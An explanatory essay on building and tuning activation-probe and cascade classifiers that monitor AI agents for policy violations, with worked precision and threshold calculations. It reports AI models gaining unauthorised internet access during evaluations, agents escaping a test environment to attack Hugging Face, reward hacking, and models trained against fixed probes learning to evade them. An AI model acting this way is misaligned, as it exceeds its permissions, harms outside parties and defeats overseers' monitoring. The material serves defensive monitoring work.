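The evidence needed to classify a cyberattack request is in its wording, but an agent's action can be prohibited even when every message looks harmless, as when the office agent widens someone's access without an approval. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied both kinds of evidence. It uses "harmful content" for a plainly harmful request or answer, and "unsafe tool use" for an action that doesn't fit its authorisation, its tool or the source of its instructions.

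The dataset contained 9,487 agent runs from six benchmarks, 3,996 of them labelled unsafe. Either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B processed the text of each run, and a linear probe scored the model's activations. Many of the runs came from other agents, so the activations often came from a different model than the one that had acted. This is useful for monitoring a model whose activations are unavailable, but it takes extra compute because the second model has to process the whole run.

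The study compares the probes with guard models, which are language models that others had fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. The strongest was AgentDoG, a guard model made for agent runs. The study measures performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs. An F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Guessing by coin toss scores about 50 out of 100 when safe and unsafe runs are equally common.

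The table gives results for the plain probe on Qwen3-4B, first after training on part of every benchmark and then after training only on the other five:

| Benchmark | Runs | Probe trained on part of it | Probe never trained on it | AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 | 95.0 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 2,250 | 77.5 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 93.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 2,293 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
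| OpenAgentSafety | 1,298 | 67.9 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 2,075 | 65.1 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Average | | 80.7 | 62.6 | 61.1 |

When trained on data from every benchmark, the probe easily beat all the guards. On the same held-out runs, AgentDoG averaged 62.3, Llama Guard 3 52.2 and Qwen3Guard 38.4. Some of the gap came from the guards' thresholds. Tuning a threshold for each guard on each benchmark raised AgentDoG to 65.5 and Qwen3Guard to 54.4, but the probe was still 15 points ahead.

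Most of that lead disappeared on unseen benchmarks. The probe's average fell by 18 points, and it scored below chance on TraceSafe. AgentDoG beat it on four of the six benchmarks, although the probe's average was slightly higher. A probe that combines activations from many layers averaged 65.7, 4.6 points above AgentDoG. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain probe averaged only 58.3, below AgentDoG, while the multi-layer probe averaged 63.5.

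The comparison is a little unfair to the probes, since AgentDoG generated over 100,000 runs and kept about half for training, while each of these probes trained on about 7,900. AgentDoG also used the same process to build ATBench, so the benchmark resembles its training data.

The fall can't be attributed to unfamiliar actions alone, because each benchmark has its own safety policy and the probe also met labels that followed different rules. TraceSafe, for instance, counts a run as unsafe if a tool's description no longer explains what its inputs mean. A probe trained on the other five benchmarks may have seen few such labels. Whatever the cause, a probe's high score on familiar benchmarks is weak evidence of how it will perform under a company's own policy.

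Unfinished runs can also differ from the training data. Jiao and Anderson tried their classifier on the beginnings of runs, although its training labels covered only complete ones. In one run, a patient asks the agent to adjust the settings of a neural implant. The score was 0.81 before the agent had responded to the request, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped an agent that might have declined. The office company avoids this particular problem by labelling single actions.

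### A table of clauses and forms

A simple way to find gaps in the data is to count the training examples for each combination of clause and form. The office company's 1,000 prohibited examples might look like this:

| Clause | Short English run | Another language | Very long run | Many turns | Inside a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1: summaries for the wrong staff | 180 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
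| X2: records sent outside | 170 | 40 | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| X3: unapproved access rights | 200 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| X4: deleted log entries | 150 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

Every clause has 250 examples, so a count by clause alone would suggest that the coverage is even. The table has five empty cells.

The probe may still catch violations in an empty cell. GAVEL's classifier learned its elements from English texts and still worked in Spanish and Mandarin. The company should therefore write test examples for the empty cells before it pays for training examples. If the probe already catches unapproved access rights in Hindi, the company should spend the money elsewhere.

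Testing each cell with 30 prohibited examples would take 600 in total. Thirty per cell is enough to find a serious failure, but not to rule out a modest one. If the probe catches all 30, its true miss rate in that cell could still be nearly 10%. The company also needs permitted examples in each cell to measure false positives.

The table can't include every combination. A run might be long, in Hindi and full of scripts, and a probe that handles each of these separately could fail when they occur together. The company can test a few combinations that are likely to occur in its own work.

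Jiao and Anderson made a related table of the hazards in their benchmarks, grouped by the fact that determines each label. Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in the material it reads, accounts for over 1,000 of the listed unsafe runs. Destructive or irreversible operations, the closest match to deleting audit logs, account for only 113. One ATBench category, generating harmful or offensive content, has three. If a classifier missed all three, its average score over the whole collection would hardly change.

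Sorting by the deciding fact is useful for the office policy too. X1 depends on the requester's role, X2 on the destination and X3 on the approval, and each of these facts may appear long before the command. X4 depends on the command itself, so good results on X4 are weak evidence that the probe can handle X1 to X3.

### Training with one clause left out

Counting examples can't reveal an action that nobody has thought of. To estimate how a classifier would handle one, a developer can leave out a clause on purpose:

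1. Remove every X4 violation from the training data.
2. Train a single probe to detect violations of the remaining clauses.
3. Set its threshold on permitted actions only.
4. Measure its recall on the X4 violations.
5. Put X4 back and repeat with each of the other clauses.

The company needs a single probe for this test, even if it deploys separate ones, because nobody expects an X2 probe to catch log deletions. If recall on the missing clause stays high, the probe has learned something violations have in common. If recall drops sharply, the company should expect the probe to miss most actions the policy doesn't cover.

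Removing the examples harms the probe less than a real gap would, because in the real dataset an action that no clause covers is still present and labelled "permitted", as turning off logging was. A second version of the test should therefore keep the X4 violations and label them "permitted". The difference in recall between the two versions shows how much harm the default label does.

Jiao and Anderson tested whether what a model represents about one kind of risk helps with another, though they didn't leave out one policy clause at a time. For unsafe tool use, they took 180 pairs of runs with identical messages and final actions, where only the tool's description differed. In one pair, the agent passes a user's password to a login tool whose inputs are called "username" and "password" in the safe version and "u" and "p" in the unsafe one. For harmful content, they used 258 pairs with the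 same scenario and tools, in which the agent behaved harmlessly in one run and produced harmful content in the other.

The guard models' own verdict scores ranked the tool-use pairs no better than chance. A direction in the activations ranked them correctly up to 94% of the time in the guards and up to 98% in ordinary language models. As a control, the researchers made the same change to a tool the agent never used. The direction's accuracy was then close to chance, so it wasn't just detecting a badly written description.

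In each ordinary language model, two estimates of the direction for the same risk, made from different pairs, were very similar (0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, where 1 means identical), but the directions for the two risks were almost at right angles. A direction estimated from one risk was also worse at ranking pairs of the other. This suggests that even many examples of harmful content can't replace examples of unsafe tool use.

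The researchers also repeated the comparison within ATBench, because the two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, but this test is less convincing than it looks. It used 250 tool-use runs, 69 harmful-content runs and 503 safe ones. They first removed the direction that separates all unsafe runs from safe ones, so that a general danger signal couldn't transfer between risks. Probes trained on one risk then had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on that risk but 0.30 to 0.37 on the other, which is worse than guessing.

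Some of that failure may come from the removal step. Let T be the average difference between the tool-use runs and the safe ones, C the same difference for harmful content, and p the share of unsafe runs that involve tool use. If the removed direction was the difference between the averages of all unsafe and all safe runs, it was pT + (1 − p)C. The parts that remain, T′ and C′, then satisfy

pT′ + (1 − p)C′ = 0

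so they must point in opposite directions. A probe that follows T′ would naturally give harmful content a low score. An ordinary probe keeps the shared direction and might do much better on a missing category. The test is good evidence that the two risks differ, but it doesn't predict what recall would be with a clause left out.

### Searching what the classifier didn't flag

Tests cover only the gaps that someone thought to test. To find the others, a company has to review traffic that its classifier let through. Reading a random sample, which a later section covers, gives an unbiased estimate of how much the classifier misses. Finding rare violations takes a more selective search, which can miss the same violations as the classifier.

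Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident that was initially missed because of a gap in the data. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts in which the models also had access, and one of those contained a fourth incident.

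The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal sources. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that passed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding known cases again is a useful check on any search. The office company could run a similar check by planting a few test violations in its unflagged records and seeing whether a search finds them.

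Such a review is only possible if the records exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use stopped Anthropic's classifiers from blocking the chats of about 50,000 contractors and kept the system from recording what the classifiers flagged. Finding those exchanges later meant searching the raw transcripts, which Anthropic eventually did by running Claude Sonnet 5 over the human side of the chats. A company that stores only flagged actions could not search for what its classifier missed, because it would have no raw records.

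### Letting the model judge its own conversations

A classifier that doesn't depend on a fixed list of clauses might catch some of what the list leaves out. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

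This resembles the added question in prompted probing, except that it uses the model's written answer instead of a probe on its activations. According to a Hindi-language ABP Live news report, each assessment takes about 10 extra tokens and increases compute by less than 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a prompted language model, so the 78% measures agreement between two models. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. The true recall of self-assessment could then be anywhere from about 70%, if it misses every harmful conversation the stronger classifier misses, to about 80%, if it catches all of them.

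If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and self-assessment catches 78% of those, a 1% false positive rate means about 13 wrong flags for every correct one. The urgency rating presumably helps reviewers decide which flagged conversations to read first.

The best reason to use self-assessment is that it can find kinds of misuse nobody listed. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped them improve their other classifiers. A report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, describes something close to a test with one category left out. It says the researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of those threats.

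That would probably be far better than most probes could do, though the report gives no false positive rate for the test. The test also differs from a probe's, because a linear probe learns what to detect from its labelled examples. Claude already knows a great deal about fraud from its general training, and keeps that knowledge when fraud is removed from the self-assessment examples. The 90% is therefore better evidence about widely recognised harms than about rules that exist in only one company.

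The office policy has many such rules. Claude might consider it reasonable to send a record to an outside lawyer after a manager approves, but the rewritten X2 prohibits it. The company could put its clauses into the instruction, but that would bring back the fixed list and any gaps in it. Adding a question about anything else that looks harmful would keep some of the advantage.

Self-assessment is also unsuitable as the only defence. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* points out that self-assessment doesn't block anything, and Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards for that. ABP Live reports that in an internal cybersecurity test where self-assessment was the only safeguard, attackers got past it 54% of the time. A user who has manipulated the model into giving a harmful answer may also have influenced its assessment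 of that answer.

The most useful cases for the office company would be those that self-assessment flags and the probes do not. If the explanation is that the agent turned off logging, the policy's author can extend X4 to cover this, and labellers can correct the old examples marked "permitted". If the explanation is that the agent put a record in a calendar invitation, the policy already covers the action, and the company needs more examples of records shared this way.

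## Setting the threshold, running the classifier and updating it

Before a company uses a trained classifier, it must choose a threshold and decide what happens to everything that scores above it. Both choices depend on how rare violations are in real use. Developers can't learn this from the training data, because they deliberately include a much higher proportion of violations than they expect to meet.

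### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are prohibited. A classifier with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 permitted exchanges. Only 90 of its 1,090 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of exchanges that are prohibited, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. Raising recall to 100% would bring precision only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would bring it to 47%.

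Few classifiers can achieve such a low rate alone, so companies add a second, more accurate classifier that checks only what the first one flags. This arrangement is a cascade. If the second stage keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones, the numbers become:

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Both stages | 85.5 | 20 | 81% |

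The second stage loses four or five violations but removes 980 wrong flags. It processes only about 1,090 exchanges in a million, so the service can afford to run a large language model at this stage.

Keeping only 2% of the wrong flags is hard because one classifier has already misclassified these exchanges. If the second stage makes similar mistakes and keeps 20% of the wrong flags, 200 remain and precision drops to 30%. A probe and a text classifier make a good pair because their mistakes overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

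A second stage can't recover violations that the first stage missed. The usual remedy is to lower the first threshold. Suppose the first stage then catches 98 violations but also flags about 50,000 permitted exchanges, or 5% of them. The same second stage would leave 93 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, which is hardly better than the original first stage alone. In practice the second stage should do better, because most of the extra wrong flags are ordinary exchanges that a good classifier can easily dismiss.

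The office agent takes about 10,000 permitted actions a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about ten wrong flags a day, which one employee could check. A small company may therefore be able to accept a rate that would give a chatbot service too many flags to check.

### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, so the range from 0% to 0.1% has only a thousandth of the weight. A classifier with zero recall in that range and 100% recall above it would have an AUROC of 0.999, but the chatbot service couldn't use it with a 0.1% limit on false positives.

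Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how far the two numbers can diverge. He trained probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each of 12 small models, and tested them partly on prompts from other datasets. He also tested existing safety classifiers, including the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma:

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
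|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Probe that subtracts one average activation from the other | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Probe that measures the angle between activations | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.94 | 30% |

The first two probes differ by 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in recall. Even the best probe would be hard to use alone on the chatbot service, because at a 1% false positive rate it would produce about 80 correct flags and 10,000 wrong ones.

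These tests used short English prompts, and the harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets. The harmful prompts all ended with a full stop and the harmless ones typically didn't, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation to stop the probes from using it. Other differences between the datasets may remain. The recall figures could therefore be too high for real conversations, which would strengthen the case for reporting recall at a low false positive rate.

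### Two ways to set the threshold

One way to set the threshold is to decide what share of harmless conversations the developer is willing to flag. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues allow the classifier to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. The developer scores a large collection of ordinary conversations and places the threshold so that 0.1% of the scores lie above it. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold falls just below the hundredth-highest score. A collection of 1,000 is too small, because the threshold would depend on a single conversation.

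This method needs no examples of violations, so gaps and label errors in those examples can't affect the threshold. They still affect how many violations the classifier catches, which the method doesn't measure.

The flag rate can also change in real use. The researchers set the thresholds for three earlier systems this way, and on real traffic the systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. These rates were all below the target, presumably because WildChat contains more borderline material than Anthropic's traffic. A company with unusual users, such as toxicologists, might see a rate above the target.

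Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted average of several error rates. Wrong flags on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and wrong flags on hard negatives 2. They want to avoid nearly all flags on ordinary users, but can accept an occasional flag on a question that closely resembles an attack. They also give rarity as a reason, writing that "true negatives are very rare", though they presumably mean attacks. Their validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected only the comparison of finished classifiers.

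The two methods can lead to different thresholds for the same classifier, as in this invented example:

| Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks missed | 50 × flagged + 5 × missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 8% | 90 |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 12% | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 25% | 130 |

The weighted method gives a threshold of 0.7, while a limit of 0.1% requires 0.9. In a million exchanges that include 100 attacks, the lower threshold catches 13 more attacks but wrongly flags about 3,000 more exchanges.

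In the chatbot service, weighting wrong flags at 50 and misses at 5 still means accepting 1,000 wrong flags for every extra attack caught, because the weights apply to rates and permitted exchanges far outnumber attacks. Ten percentage points of recall are ten attacks, while 1 percentage point of false positives is 10,000 exchanges, and these weights make the two equally important. A service willing to accept only 20 wrong flags per extra attack caught would have to weight wrong flags about 500 times as heavily as misses. Anyone who uses this method should do this calculation with their own estimate of how common violations are.

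A fixed limit on wrong flags is safer for a classifier that refuses requests by itself, because the company knows in advance roughly how many users it will wrongly refuse. The first stage of a cascade only selects traffic for the second stage to check, so its threshold can be lower. In a cascade without probes, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from their own tests, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go to the second stage.

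The office company can choose a separate threshold for each clause. Wrongly blocking a log deletion delays an administrator by a few minutes, but missing one may permanently destroy evidence, so the threshold for X4 can be low. The agent summarizes customer records every day, so a low threshold for X1 would constantly interrupt people.

### Anthropic's cascade

The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts with the linear probe described earlier, which scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too. The final score combines both:

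final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are scores before the sigmoid function, so they can be negative. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, and the exchange would pass with a final threshold of 0. If the classifier's score were −3, the final score would be 0.3 and the exchange would not pass, because the probe's score still counts after the second stage has run.

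Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it ran alongside the existing system without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate. It amounts to 500 refusals per million exchanges. If only 100 of those million exchanges were truly prohibited, at least 400 of the refusals would be wrong. The actual number of prohibited exchanges isn't public.

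Here is how the system compares with its predecessors. The costs are relative to the oldest system:

| System | Compute cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
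| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Nearly all the compute saved in the last step comes from replacing the small language model, which processed all the traffic and used about 77% of the older cascade's compute. The second stage used the remaining 6.4 or so while receiving about 10% of traffic. At 5.5% of traffic, it would use about 3.5, which matches the figure in the table, so the probe uses almost no compute.

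The probe cascade refuses more traffic than the two systems before it. The paper compares the cascade's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. But the rate had already fallen to 0.036% before the researchers added probes, so the probes don't explain the improvement.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

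One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with confidence. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at the older cascade's rate, there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would be 12%. In the main test of the cascade without probes, nobody found an attack that worked on every question either, but experts outside that test later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A similar effort might also succeed against the newer system.

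### Google DeepMind's cascade

Anthropic's probe can let an exchange through on its own but can't refuse one without a further check. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe can do both on its own, using two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only those in between.

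The simplest way to choose the thresholds is to set them at equal distances above and below the probe's usual threshold. The researchers got better results by trying different pairs of thresholds on validation data. There is no reason for the distances to be equal, because a wrong flag and a missed attack aren't equally harmful.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower combined error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The paper reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so either the two figures come from different thresholds or the prompts sent to Flash are shorter than average. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

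Sending more prompts to the cascade's language model increased the error beyond a certain point, because the probe was already better at the clear cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model than Flash, was a worse second stage at every level of spending. Used alone, Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more attacks of every kind. A developer should test the second stage on the task rather than assume that the most capable model is the best judge.

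Google has deployed probes in Gemini, but the paper presents the cascade as an experiment. The researchers warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the classifier.

### OpenAI's layers

A classifier's threshold only matters where the classifier is running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The attack began in cybersecurity evaluations where, as OpenAI later acknowledged, it had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

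OpenAI described an expanded system on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, it has four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes flag anything that might be a concern, at the price of many false alarms |
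| 1 | A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can read the full history and run code in isolation |
| 3 | For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person |

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag to the second layer. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

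Reinforcement-learning runs for the most advanced models and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the language-model reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes but doesn't explain further. This may mean that the probes would flag so much of this activity that they would save little work.

The company replayed the July attack with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this reconstruction has appeared. In a real case in September, the monitors took less than 15 minutes to catch a model reaching the internet from a training run. Since the most advanced training runs skip the probes, the later layers alone may have caught it.

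OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal ones that use tools. OpenAI combines monitoring with other protections, including isolated environments and training the models to behave well. Its *Safety Systems* page also lists work on activation classifiers that help interrupt policy-violating behaviour in real time. The same probe would need a higher threshold for interrupting an agent than for sending its transcript to a reviewer, because interruption requires far fewer false alarms.

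Other companies are building probes for agents too. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games its task to earn a reward, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sees the Hugging Face attack as an extreme example of reward hacking, because the agents were trying to find out how to cheat on their evaluation.

### Reviewing a random sample of what passed

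Reviewing a random sample of unflagged exchanges gives a rough estimate of how many violations a classifier misses, which flags alone can't provide. Suppose the chatbot service reviews 5% of its unflagged exchanges, and its classifier misses 10 violations in every million exchanges. The sample from one million exchanges contains about 50,000 exchanges and, on average, half a missed violation. It has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one.

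After ten million exchanges, the sample should contain about five missed violations. Each had a one-in-twenty chance of selection, so five in the sample suggest about 100 in total. If the classifier correctly flagged 900 violations over the same period, then

estimated recall = 900 / (900 + 5 / 0.05) = 90%

The estimate is rough because finding five is compatible with about 30 to 230 missed violations, so the true recall could be between 79% and 97%. It is still far better than no estimate, and it gets more precise as the service keeps sampling.

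The calculation depends on the reviewer identifying violations correctly. A language model reviewer that wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted exchanges will raise about 50 false alarms in each sample of 50,000, a hundred times the number of real violations. People have to check the flagged exchanges before counting them as violations. If the reviewer tends to miss the same violations as the probe, it will find too few of the probe's misses and the estimated recall will be too high.

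Reviewing a random 5% of traffic would also nearly double the work of Anthropic's second stage, which receives about 5.5%. A company can reduce the work by sampling unevenly. It might review half of the actions that score just below the threshold and 1% of the rest, then count each violation found in the first group as 2 and each one in the second as 100. This gives an unbiased estimate and finds more violations for the same effort. But each violation found in the second group adds 100 to the estimate, and violations of an unfamiliar kind are most likely to be in that group.

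For the office company, 5% is about 500 actions a day. A language model could review those, and an employee could check whatever it flags.

### What to redo after a change

The policy, the agent's model and the agent's work will all change while the classifier is in service. Each change affects different parts of the dataset:

| What changed | Text | Labels | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of a clause | Keep | Redo the affected rows | Keep |
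| The agent's model | Keep | Keep, if they describe the text | Record again |
| The agent gets a new tool | Add examples | Label the new rows | Record for the new rows |

In every case the developer then has to retrain the probe, test it and set its threshold again.

If the company extends X4 to cover turning off logging, someone has to find and correct the examples of this that labellers had marked "permitted", including those in the test set. A search for commands that change the logging settings would find most of them, and a record of which clause each labeller applied would make the search easier. If the company adds an exception that lets the agent send customers their own records, some rows labelled "prohibited" under X2 become permitted. The saved activations remain valid in both cases, because the text and the model have not changed.

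After a change of model, the old probe's AUROC can be misleading. Llorente-Saguer tested a probe fitted to the Gemma-3 base model on the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.922, which might look acceptable, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 17.5%. A probe fitted to the instruction-tuned version's own activations had a recall of 75.1%.

In the three other model families, the old probe lost at most 0.010 in AUROC and about 7 percentage points in recall. A developer can't tell in advance how much an update will degrade the old probe, but recording the activations again takes little work compared with labelling. His probes needed only 200 examples, though a probe for a subtle clause will need more.

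A probe may need a new threshold after an update even if it still ranks examples well. If every score rises slightly, a threshold that used to flag 0.1% of permitted actions might flag 1%. The company can catch this by first running the new version in a shadow deployment and comparing its flags with the old version's.

### New examples from reviewed flags

Once people have reviewed a classifier's flags, the company has real, labelled examples that it should use to update the classifier. The wrong flags are excellent hard negatives, because each one is a permitted action from real use that the classifier misclassified. The correct flags are less useful, because they show only violations that the classifier already catches.

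The unflagged actions are the bigger danger. Nearly all of them are permitted, but adding them all to the training data as "permitted" would mislabel the violations that the probe missed. Suppose the agent pastes customer records into calendar invitations 100 times and the probe catches 30. The other 70 leaks would get the wrong label. A new probe that fits these labels would give a typical leak of this kind a score of about 0.3, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would miss even some of the leaks that the old probe caught. Each repeat of the process could make the probe miss more leaks.

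Examples of missed violations have to come from other sources, such as the random sample, complaints, or a second system that works differently. The company should add these to the training data too, but not use them again to estimate recall, because the retrained probe has learned from them. The next estimate needs a new sample.

### Training the model against its own probe

Besides monitoring an agent, a company could use a working probe's scores to train the agent's model by rewarding low scores. The model might then learn to get a low score while still doing the prohibited thing, which would also make the probe useless for monitoring.

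*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared two ways of doing this. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and Mistral 7B, which had little refusal training. They trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails. At each step, the model wrote new answers, the probes scored its activations, and training adjusted the model to move the scores towards harmless. A second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

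In one version, the probes stayed fixed, and the model soon learned to satisfy them, reducing the training penalty to zero. But its answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful an answer is from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probes' boundaries, but the behaviour had changed much less.

In the other version, the researchers updated the probes after every change to the model. They reused the labelled answers and computed only new activations, much as a developer would after a model update. This time the harmful answers became much less harmful, and the selected models kept at least 95% of the original performance on general tests.

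The method also worked for honesty. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several linear probes at each layer. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) concluded that groups of probes are largely unnecessary if the developer can retrain the probe, but it studied toxic language, so whether groups are needed may depend on the behaviour.

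A low score doesn't specify what the model should do instead. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model treated "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their answers, particularly Mistral's, were broken text. An office agent trained this way might send suppliers nonsense instead of customer records.

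The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. Training against probes had therefore not hidden the information from a new probe. But these AUROC figures come from tests with 250 examples of each class, where a 1% false positive rate means two or three wrong flags, so they can't be used to tell whether a new probe would still work at the low false positive rates a service needs. The attacks in the study were also not designed to defeat this kind of training.

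If the office company tries this method, it should monitor the finished agent with a new probe, not the one it trained against. It needs to record new activations, train the new probe on them and set a new threshold. It should test the probe on violations that weren't used to train the model.
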